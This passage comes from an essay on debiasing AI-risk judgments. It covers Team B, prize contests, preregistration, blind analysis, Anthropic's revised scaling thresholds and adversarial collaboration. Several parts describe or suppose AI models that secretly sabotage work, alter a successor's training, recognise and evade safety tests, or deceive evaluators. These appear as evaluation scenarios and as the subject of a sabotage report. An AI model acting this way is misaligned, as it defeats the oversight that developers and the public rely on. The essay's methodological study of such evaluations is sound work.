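*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) used a similar design to study whether groups keep putting money into a losing course of action. Groups did so less when they had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. An advocate may therefore work best by getting a group to consider doubts that some members already have, which would be little help to a safety team or campaign group whose members all agree.

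Dissent can help a group even when the dissenters are wrong. In another experiment, 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. No member had enough information to identify the best one, so members had to pool what they knew. Groups that began by agreeing on a worse candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began in disagreement succeeded significantly more often, even when no member had initially preferred the best candidate.

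Schwenk's and Nemeth's results are compatible. Schwenk compared the quality of decisions made with and without criticism, while Nemeth compared what people thought of when the criticism was assigned and when it was sincere. An assigned critic can expose a real fault in a plan and also leave its supporters more attached to it, because they feel it has survived a challenge. A risk assessor can reasonably use a devil's advocate to find mistakes, but the fact that a conclusion held up against one is very weak evidence for it.

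Disagreement can also do harm. When De Dreu and Weingart pooled studies of working teams, those with more disagreement about their tasks tended to perform worse. This may be partly because failing teams have more to argue about. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018) reports that four decades of research on real disagreement about company strategy had produced inconsistent findings.

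### Team B

The best-known rival team worked for the US government in 1976. Every year the intelligence agencies wrote a joint official assessment of Soviet nuclear forces, called a National Intelligence Estimate. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, made up mostly of business executives, retired officers and other public figures, thought these estimates were too reassuring. It had some evidence for this, since the 1964 estimate had predicted 400 to 700 Soviet intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970 and the actual number was 1,371.

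In August 1975 the board's chairman, George Anderson, asked President Ford to commission a "competitive analysis" by outsiders. William Colby, the director of the CIA, resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed the following year. Pipes's *Team B* (1986) quotes the board's former secretary as saying that a CIA review of its own record was so damning that Bush had no choice. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* instead emphasises that Ford was facing a challenge from hard-liners in his own party and gave in to the board's pressure.

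Three outside panels had access to the same secret data as the official estimators. One studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, one studied Soviet air defences, and one studied Soviet objectives. "Team B" now usually means the panel on objectives, whose chair was Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia.

Accounts differ on who chose the members. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) says the advisory board took an active role in choosing them. Pipes says the CIA recruited him and he then chose the rest, subject to its approval. He took two names from the CIA's list and proposed nine others, of whom it accepted seven. The members included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which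 had long taken a darker view of Soviet intentions than the CIA. Pulcini describes Nitze, Graham, Pipes and another member, Paul Wolfowitz, as well-known critics of arms talks or détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow. When Pipes asked officials whether his panel should act as judges or advocates, they told him to make the strongest case he could if he disagreed with the official estimate.

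The Senate committee found that the two technical panels had a real exchange with the official estimators and made a clearly constructive contribution. Discussions with Pipes's panel were less productive. It spent much of its effort criticising old estimates instead of writing alternatives to the current one, and the two sides had little exchange on the broader issues. The CIA made matters worse by sending junior analysts to debate generals, senior officials and professors. Pipes recalls that a question left one of them speechless. Garbled details then leaked to the press.

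The committee thought outside review was a good idea but concluded that the objectives panel was "so structured that the outcome of the exercise was predetermined". If that is literally true, the panel would have reached the same verdict whatever the files contained. In that case, the verdict had a likelihood ratio of 1 and was no evidence about the Soviet Union, although the panel's arguments might still have been good.

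Three senators added separate views:

- Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. He pointed out that the agencies could already record dissent in the official estimates, and often did.
- Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to choose people who disagreed with the estimators, since the purpose was to find out why past estimates had been misleading. He added that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call it biased.
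- Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged the procedure while refusing to say which side was right. He wanted separate teams, each making the best case it could from the evidence.

Pipes defended the panel on similar grounds. He argued that a factual claim is true or false regardless of its author's motives, and that critics had attacked the panel's motives without asking whether the Soviet Union was seeking nuclear superiority. He also pointed out that a recently retired CIA employee had drafted the committee's report, so the people judging Team B had commitments too. The committee revised the draft after panel members protested.

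### How the estimates turned out

Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* compares Team B's claims with what was later learned about Soviet forces. Virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate proved wrong, and its specific errors all exaggerated the danger. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. The team also predicted a mobile missile defence system that never appeared. It described a relentless military build-up that economic problems would not restrain, although Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending. In 1982 the CIA concluded that this spending had grown by about 2% a year since 1976, not the 4–5% it had previously estimated.

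Team B had no evidence that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without using sound, and its members considered this absence ominous. But if finding such a programme would have been alarming, not finding one should have been at least slightly reassuring.

Garthoff had worked on arms control for the US government and had his own view of détente, but that view doesn't affect the number of bombers. Soviet leaders' intentions are harder to establish. Garthoff says there is no evidence that they ever believed they could survive and win a nuclear war, but he acknowledges that the question can't be fully resolved.

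The official estimators weren't reliably right either. A 1989 CIA review, cited by Garthoff, found that every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. The advisory board had correctly noticed that the estimates of the 1960s were too low, but by the time it got its rival team, the estimates were too high, and Team B argued for raising them further.

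Team B had some useful effects. In a letter replying to Pipes's article, the official in charge of the 1976 estimate gave the three panels some credit for the greater attention that later estimates paid to Soviet military doctrine. He denied, however, that the agencies had simply adopted Team B's views, some of which he called "quite extreme". The credit he gave the panels fits Nemeth's findings, since Pipes and his colleagues were sincere dissenters who made the estimators think about things they had neglected.

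Choosing rivals for their opinions adds a second bias to the first. The two cancel out only if they are equal and opposite, which nobody can know in advance. A government would repeat the board's mistake if it suspected AI developers of playing down risk and appointed only well-known pessimists to check their work. So would a developer that responded to its worried safety staff by hiring a panel of sceptics. The Senate committee recommended panels with a broad range of views. Another option is to commission two rival teams with opposite leanings and have each check the other's claims. The technical panels' success is also a reason to give rivals narrow questions where possible, though the committee judged only how well those panels worked with the estimators and did not assess their accuracy.

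### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

With an open contest, an organization doesn't have to choose its critics. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed its views on AI. It published those views first, putting the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most work, at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100. If AGI arrived by 2070, the fund thought there was a 15% chance that losing control of it would cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential.

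Anyone who moved that 15% below 7% or above 35% could win $500,000, and anyone who moved it below 3% or above 75% could win $1.5 million. The fund's staff would decide whether they had been persuaded, and a panel of superforecasters could award smaller prizes as a check on them.

Stating the estimates and thresholds in advance made it harder for the fund to pretend later that it had agreed with its critics all along. The contest also rewarded arguments in both directions, but raising the estimate took stronger evidence. Moving from 15% to 3% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 6 against catastrophe, whereas moving from 15% to 75% takes a ratio of 17 in favour. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the fund's team resigned, and the contest ended before the December deadline without any winners, so we will never know how the staff would have judged the entries.

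Open Philanthropy ran a smaller successor in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes for six essays. The contest asked about the chance of AGI by 2043 and the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. Open Philanthropy chose the judges. Essays could win by raising considerations that might influence the judges' views, so the judges could award every prize without changing their minds by any set amount.

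The two first prizes, of $50,000 each, went to essays that challenged common arguments for worrying about AI. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that investors don't expect transformative AI within 30 years. If they did, they argued, real interest rates should be higher, because people who expect to become very rich or to die soon have less reason to save. Quintin Pope argued that human evolution provides no evidence that an AI system's abilities will suddenly grow beyond its developers' control.

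Most of the other winners also gave reasons for lower estimates. David Wheaton argued that AI systems are very unlikely to become deceptive by default, and Michael Cohen argued that training AI to imitate people is probably safe. Zach Freitas-Groff used historical comparisons to set a starting probability for an AI takeover. Alex Bates reworked Carlsmith's argument using ranges instead of single probabilities, and concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that most of the danger comes from a minority of possible worlds.

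Open Philanthropy had spent years funding work on AI risk, and to its credit it paid for arguments that the risk was smaller. But it said the judges didn't endorse everything in the winning essays and had liked some for arguing clearly for conclusions they rejected. It announced no change in its estimates. A funder can therefore reward its critics generously and still carry on as before, either because the criticism wasn't good enough or because the funder didn't want to accept it. Publishing each judge's probabilities from before and after reading the finalists would have shown how much the essays changed those probabilities, though not whether they changed enough.

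## Commitments made before the evidence arrives

The Future Fund fixed its thresholds before anyone entered its contest, and scientists and AI developers make similar commitments. An author who settles the test, the analysis or the response before seeing the results has fewer chances to bend them. There are four common versions:

- Preregistration: researchers publish a dated plan for a study before they see the data.
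- Registered report: a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before any results exist.
- Blind analysis: researchers work on data with the results hidden or altered until they have settled on a method.
- Capability threshold: an AI developer names an ability that a future model might have and says what it will do if a model gets there.

### Registered reports and positive results

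In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

The 96% is harder to explain than the 44%. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* cites estimates that power in psychology is typically below 50%, and perhaps as low as 35%. At 50% power, even psychologists who tested only true hypotheses would get positive results just half the time. So either many failures never appear in ordinary journals, or researchers adjust their analyses until they get a positive result. Registered reports could reach 44% without either problem. If they have 90% power and a false hypothesis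 passes 5% of the time, 44% of their results would be positive when 46% of their hypotheses were true.

A lower share of positive results suggests less bias but doesn't prove it, because researchers may choose registered reports for claims they already doubt. Of the 71 in the study, 41 were replications, which people often run because they doubt the original finding. But even among the other 30, only half had positive results, far below 96%.

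Carelessness, which can also make studies miss real effects, doesn't seem to be the explanation here. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a comparison in which 353 researchers rated registered reports as more rigorous than similar ordinary papers and no less creative. Scheel and colleagues say only that less bias is a plausible part of the explanation.

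Parapsychology is a useful test of study registration because most scientists think the field has no real effects to find, so fewer positive results should mean greater accuracy. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* began reviewing studies in advance in the mid-1970s. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) compared the journal's registered and unregistered studies over 17 years and found what it calls circumstantial evidence that registration reduced questionable practices.

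Registered reports restrain journals as well as authors, and journals may account for much of the difference. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, against 48% of negative ones. Preregistration alone doesn't stop a journal from rejecting a dull result, and its effects look smaller. *Preregistration in practice* describes two earlier comparisons. Preregistered studies had positive results 64% of the time against 79% for other studies in one, and 48% against 66% in the other, though both samples included some registered reports. The paper's own comparison, of 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered, found no reduction in positive results.

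Researchers also depart from their plans. In 2021 Aline Claesen and colleagues checked 27 preregistered studies from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only two followed their plans completely. One of the others disclosed every change, and nine disclosed none. A change may be sensible, for example when a planned analysis turns out not to suit the data, but readers can't judge it unless the researchers disclose it.

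An AI developer decides for itself what to publish, so it could register a safety test and then leave the result out of its risk report. A useful plan would therefore include a promise to publish the result whatever it is, and someone outside the company should hold a dated copy of the plan.

### Hiding the answer until the method is settled

MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) recall that Richard Feynman and others noticed that new estimates of physical constants were often closer to the published values than the margins of error should have allowed. Physicists who get a surprising number look for mistakes and correct them, but they stop looking once they get the number they expected. Applicants for research jobs at the World Bank showed a weak version of this habit when they checked their data.

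Blind analysis keeps researchers from stopping their analysis because they see the answer they expected. A computer or a colleague adds a secret number to every measurement, or shuffles the labels that show which group is which. The researchers clean the data, fix their software and choose their methods without knowing which answer each choice favours. Then they reveal the true result and report it.

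The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, measured how fast particles called muons wobble in a magnetic field. Two physicists outside the team set the experiment's clock to a secret frequency, so the team could analyse the wobble but couldn't calculate the final result. In 2021 the team finished its analysis, agreed to reveal the frequency and found that its result matched an earlier experiment's. Readers had more reason to trust the match because nobody could have adjusted the analysis to produce it.

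MacCoun and Perlmutter want biologists, psychologists and social scientists to adopt the method too. They list motives that distort research, such as wanting to support one's own theory, refute a competitor or avoid publishing something odd. They argue mostly from how bias works and from physicists' experience, but there is also direct evidence from medicine. In 2012 Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues pooled 21 trials in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others didn't. On average, those who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36%.

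Blinding may also be easier to stick to than preregistration. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* recommends it as an alternative. It needs at least two people, one to disguise the data and one to analyse it. In 2023 Alexandra Sarafoglou and colleagues gave the same data to 120 teams and had 61 preregister an analysis and 59 use blinding. The blinded teams departed from their plans less often. The study didn't test whether their answers were more accurate.

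AI evaluators could use blinding when they grade ambiguous transcripts. A colleague would mix the new model's transcripts with those of older models and remove the models' names. The graders would agree on what counts as deception, grade every transcript and only then learn which model produced each one. Some graders would probably recognise the new model's style, and blinding can't correct a badly chosen set of tests. But it takes little effort, and it protects against bias from both campaigners who want to find deception and developers who don't.

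### One company's thresholds since 2023

AI developers make advance commitments of another kind in their safety frameworks. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause the training of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever their abilities outran its safety measures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it called this perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy. One trigger was a model succeeding on half of a list of tasks that tested whether it could gather resources and survive without human help. It also promised to define the tests for each new level of danger before training models that reached the level below.

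Anthropic had trouble following the policy to the letter within a year. In October 2024, according to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted finishing one round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It had also replaced the tasks listed in the policy without amending the policy, which was ambiguous about whether it had to. It judged that none of this had made its models much less safe, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

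By then Anthropic had turned its attention from models that survive on their own to models that speed up AI research. The table shows how the thresholds for autonomy and AI research changed.

| Date | What would cross the threshold | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | A model succeeds on half of the listed survival tasks | Pause training or delay release if the required safety measures aren't ready |
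| March 2025 | A model can do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher; a second, higher threshold covers a dramatic acceleration of AI progress | Strengthen safeguards and, at the lower threshold, explain how it has reduced the risk from misaligned models |
| July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Carry out its own plans for security, monitoring and reporting, and recommend stricter measures for the whole industry |

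In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with one that had no entry-level threshold.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* attributes the weaker response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while careless rivals carried on, the rivals would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. It therefore commits only to its own plans and says it can't follow its industry-wide recommendations alone.

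Anthropic then declared the threshold crossed. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that in a filing for its share sale on November 10, the company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model didn't appear to meet the threshold. The evaluator METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed it.

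*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The pause resembles part of what the company promised in 2023, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), describes the company's recent steps as voluntary. Anthropic can end a voluntary pause when it likes, whereas the 2023 promise tied any pause to specific safety measures.

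On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended its security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously made an exception only for the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Other developers have also loosened their frameworks. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI gave itself the option to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

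### Honest learning or moved goalposts

Anthropic warned in 2023 that it would have to revise the policy, and compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it". It has since published each version with its reasons. Some changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The July threshold also counts a doubling of progress that Anthropic only expects, which let Anthropic declare the threshold crossed before any single model had met it. A company that only wanted to avoid crossing the threshold would hardly have done that. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company won't follow, though it worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse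 to weaken their own commitments.

The less charitable reading is that Anthropic removed a threshold just as its models were approaching it, and declared the remaining one crossed only after making the consequences milder. The people bound by the policy can also rewrite it, since the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

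Anthropic's reasons for changing its tests are more convincing than its reasons for weakening its response. Its models had become too capable for the tests. It weakened its response because of competition, which it had already considered in 2023, when it refused to count rivals' models in measuring how much risk its own added, explicitly to avoid a "race to the bottom". It may have learned since then that rivals would be less careful than it had hoped, but it could have made the original promise conditional on how careful they were.

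Such disputes would be easier to settle with a better record of whether the developer changed a rule before or after learning how its next model performed, and what the old rule would have required for that model. The record would also list every change that made the policy stricter or looser. If most of the loosening came shortly before a rule would have applied, that would favour the less charitable reading. Campaign groups should keep the same kind of record, because they too can change their standards after seeing the evidence, for example by predicting disaster at one level of capability and moving the warning to the next level when nothing happens.

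Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a promise the company made on February 19, 2026, to build an internal system by January 1, 2027, that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to look for them. Anthropic said it had moderate confidence of meeting the deadline. On October 19 it reported meeting the goal on October 6, after comparing the system with bounties it had run between April and September. Readers can see exactly what Anthropic promised and when, but the company judged its own success, and the goal concerned its work rather than the size of a risk.

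### A commitment with numbers

An author can make a similar commitment about an estimate. Suppose an assessor publishes the following on January 1, 2027 (all the details are invented):

- I give a 20% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI developer will confirm that one of its models secretly altered the training of its successor.
- By June 30, 2027, a named outside evaluator will run the leading model through 1,000 simulated training jobs and publish the result.
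- If the model secretly alters five or more jobs, I will raise my estimate to 60%.
- If it alters four or fewer, I will lower my estimate to 10%.

These numbers come from the assessor's estimate that the model has a 60% chance of altering five or more jobs if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The overall chance of that result is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 20%. Bayes' rule then puts the probability of the claim at 0.12 ÷ 0.20, or 60%, after an alarming result and 0.08 ÷ 0.80, or 10%, after a reassuring one.

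The assessor has a 20% chance of going up by 40 points and an 80% chance of going down by 10. Those come to +8 and −8, so the expected revision is zero. Probability theory requires this of any consistent set of estimates. If *H* is the claim and *E* is the alarming result:

*P*(*H*) = *P*(*E*) × *P*(*H* given *E*) + *P*(not *E*) × *P*(*H* given not *E*)

Someone who expects the evidence to make them more worried on average should be more worried already.

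This check can expose a bias before the test takes place. Suppose a campaigner starts with the same 20% estimate and 20% chance of an alarming result. The campaigner promises to raise the estimate to 60% if the result is alarming but keep it at 20% if it isn't, reasoning that a clever model would hide its behaviour. The probability-weighted average of those two estimates is 28%. A developer promises to lower the estimate to 10% after a reassuring result but keep it at 20% after an alarming one, reasoning that a software fault probably caused the alarm. That average is 12%. Both plan to count only the evidence they like, as Team B did when it found no sign of a Soviet submarine detector but remained worried about one.

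An author can still pass the check by choosing a weak test. If the alarming result had an 11% chance when the claim was true and a 10% chance when it was false, it would raise the estimate only from 20% to about 22%. Readers should therefore look at how much the author would change the estimate, and an opponent should help choose the test. The commitment should also cover what happens if nobody runs the test. Staying at 20% is reasonable if the evaluator ran out of money, but not if the developer cancelled the test after seeing early results.

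### When models outgrow the tests

The strongest practical objection to making commitments in advance is that AI changes too quickly. A test that separates safe models from dangerous ones in January may be too easy by June, or models may have learned to recognise it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities they track are getting harder to measure. Anthropic says it can no longer give much advance detail about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

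One answer is to define the quantity that matters in advance and let the tests change. For example, Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. If AI systems would normally become 9 times more capable in a year, on some agreed measure, doubling the pace would make them 81 times more capable, the equivalent of two normal years of progress. A definition like this will outlast any particular test, but applying it takes a lot of judgment. In August, Anthropic estimated that the pace had less than doubled, but the outside evaluator wasn't sure whether the threshold had been crossed.

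Waiting for measurements can also mean acting too late. Zinner points out that by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. That is a good reason to let expectations trigger a threshold. But Anthropic has kept some of the relevant forecasts private, so outsiders can't check the expectation that led to its decision in November. A developer that acts on forecasts should at least give them to an outside body in advance, so they can later be compared with what happened.

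Developers can also decide in advance how they will replace a test. They could run the old and new tests on a model whose behaviour they already know, then set the new pass mark before trying the next model. Blind grading would let them adapt their methods to unexpected behaviour without knowing which answer the changes favoured. Commitments can also be short-lived. Anthropic's policy requires a risk report every three to six months, so each report could set the tests and pass marks for the next one.

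## Adversarial collaboration

An author's advance commitment to a test is worth more if an opponent helped choose the test. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree first agree on a test and on what each result would mean, then run the study together. According to *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method as an alternative to the usual cycle of critique and reply, which he considered a waste of effort.

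In 2001 Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman published a protocol for adversarial collaboration and a trial of it. Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about a well-known error, in which people judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Hertwig thought the error would largely disappear if people estimated numbers of women instead of probabilities. Mellers refereed their experiments, which didn't completely end the dispute.

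The method's leading advocates today are the psychologists Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock. They argue, in Bowes and colleagues' summary, that working with an opponent stops researchers from choosing the methods most likely to support their own hypothesis and ignoring equally relevant ones. Preregistration alone can't prevent this, because an author can register a biased test and then follow the plan perfectly.

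### The protocol

Versions of the protocol differ in detail, but a full one has these steps:

1. Each side restates the other's view until the other side accepts the summary.
2. The two sides look for a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change someone's view on the larger dispute, and design a test of it together.
3. Each side records what it expects to happen, what would change its mind, and how it would interpret a result it didn't expect.
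4. A neutral referee keeps these records, settles arguments about the design and controls the data.
5. Everyone publishes the results together, whatever they are. If the sides still disagree, each adds its own comments, at a length fixed in advance.

Under the 2001 protocol, both sides were also to expect an inconclusive first study, and each could propose a further experiment. People who dislike a result tend to notice flaws they had missed when they approved the design, and a second experiment can test those objections. If one side withdrew, the referee could publish with the other.

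The developer and the campaign group that filled in the ACH matrix could use this protocol to find out whether a model inclined to sabotage would behave well during tests. They could ask an outside laboratory to train ten models to secretly sabotage work, then give the standard tests to those ten and to ten ordinary models. The developer might predict that at most three of the models trained to sabotage would pass, and the campaign group might predict at least seven.

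Suppose all the ordinary models pass. If eight of the ten saboteurs also pass, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 for the claim that a model is dangerous, so someone who thought the claim 10% likely should lower their estimate only to about 8%. If two saboteurs pass, the ratio is 0.2 and the estimate should fall to about 2%. The campaigner might reasonably object that a model trained to sabotage could behave differently from one that developed the tendency by itself, but has to raise this objection before seeing how many pass.

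### Results in other fields

One of the largest adversarial collaborations tested two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the front of the brain plays a central part in this. Integrated information theory places consciousness mainly in a densely connected region at the back of the brain. The Cogitate Consortium, whose experimenters were committed to neither theory, recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images and published the results in *Nature* in 2025.

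Supporters of workspace theory and integrated information theory had approved the predictions. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was mostly missing. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible, and the researchers didn't find this either. Some of each theory's other predictions matched the results better. The leading supporters of both theories still hold them.

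*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from a separate collaboration on consciousness, explains why a failed prediction may not be decisive. Every theory has to make a prediction about the experiment, and searching for an experiment that meets this requirement can lead researchers to a side issue. Some theories also need extra assumptions before they predict anything, so their supporters have little confidence in the prediction and can blame the assumptions when it fails.

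A more precise question can produce a clearer answer. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* cites the Transparent Psi Project, in which believers in extrasensory perception and critics of it worked together to repeat an experiment where people had seemed to sense the future. In the repeat, people guessed correctly about half the time, as they would by chance.

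The collaboration on political rigidity described earlier shows how much opponents can settle before collecting data. Bowes and colleagues listed 44 ways in which researchers had measured rigidity and dropped any that at least one of them considered flawed. The only measure they all accepted was how far people change their beliefs when shown evidence. They then tested political statements and sources on 2,012 people to find ones that favoured neither side, and left the analysis to a moderator who had not published first-authored work supporting any of the rival views.

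The collaborators deliberately did not agree in advance on how large a difference would matter. Afterward, they agreed on how small the differences were, but acknowledged that supporters of two rival theories could each read the result as reasonably strong support for their own. Setting a minimum size beforehand would have made these conflicting readings harder to defend. An AI collaboration that agreed to "look for deception" without specifying how much would matter could expect the same outcome.

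AI can now do some of the preparation. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. Language models extracted each side's claims, identified the main disagreements and drafted experiments, which the researchers then refined. People overestimated even more when the minority in the display was also a minority in their own community. After seeing the results, the two camps differed less in their confidence in the main hypotheses. Nobody ran the same collaboration without AI, so we can't tell how much the language models contributed.

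That kind of convergence seems to be uncommon. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 participants in 13 collaborations. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Five complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough, and nobody said the results favoured their opponent's view over their own. Opposing sides usually can't both be right about the results, so motivated reasoning may survive even in a study designed to prevent it.

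Most participants thought the work was better than their other research, and 27 of the 29 would consider doing it again. They recommended choosing a reasonable opponent, appointing a referee both sides trust and writing everything down. One referee also analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which. However, everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a collaboration, so the results leave out people whose projects collapsed. The researchers also relied on participants' own accounts of how good the work was and whether they had changed their minds.

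Adversarial collaboration therefore has a better record of improving tests than of changing the minds of the people who design them. Better tests can still be useful, because readers without a prior commitment may learn from them even when the designers don't change their minds. The evidence also has an allegiance problem, because Tetlock and Clark both co-wrote the rigidity study, the AI-assisted study and the survey of participants. Their finding that few people change their minds is more credible than their praise for the method, because an advocate would not hope to report it.

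### The 2023 collaboration on AI risk

Tetlock also helped run the most thorough adversarial collaboration on AI risk so far, which produced the 250-fold disagreement cited at the start. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI, and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). *Risk Analysis* published a shorter version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025.

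The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected each of them to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. The organisers defined existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years.

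For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, made forecasts and argued on a private online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group. They tried to summarise each other's views and then find cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Moderators attended most of the calls and stepped in when discussions became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

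| Probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Range at the start | 4% to 65% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but the discussions may not have caused this. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to how seriously governments and the public had begun to take AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the project began. Without a comparison group that followed the news but took no part in the project, we can't separate the effect of the discussions from that of the news. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

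Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. In a final survey, participants listed the other side's best arguments, and their lists largely matched what the other side had written. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. The concerned group said that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Soares and Carlsmith had the same dispute about which outcome an author should break into steps.

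The two groups also trusted different kinds of reasoning. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and was more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments. These habits affect how people read almost any evidence about AI, which may be why eight weeks of discussing particular claims changed so little.

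### How to compute the value of a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes each on forecasts for 33 of them and about an hour each on four questions, three of which would resolve by 2030. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider existential catastrophe if it did happen. The researchers worked out how likely each person should consider catastrophe if it didn't.

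To show how informative a good crux was, Rosenberg and colleagues describe someone who starts at 25%. This person thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it does, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. As consistency requires, these average out at the starting estimate:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The person expects to move by 7.5 percentage points on average, up or down. But a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than one from 15% to 18%, so the researchers used a logarithmic measure. Their published figures match the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a probability *p*, entropy is:

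*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₁₀ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₁₀(1 − *p*)

The measure of a person's uncertainty about whether AI will cause a catastrophe is zero when they are certain either way and highest when they put the probability at 50%. At 25% it is 0.244. If the crux event happens, it falls to 0.101, and if the event doesn't happen, it rises to 0.264. Weighting these outcomes by their probabilities, 20% and 80%, gives about 0.231, so learning whether the event happens should reduce the person's uncertainty by about 0.013. That is about 5% of the 0.244 reduction from knowing for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

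That figure was typical of the best crux for each concerned participant. The equivalent for the sceptics was nearly 10%, but of a much smaller amount of uncertainty, since someone at 0.1% is already almost sure. Both figures are probably too high, because picking each person's best question from a long list of quick guesses favours questions whose value was overestimated by chance.

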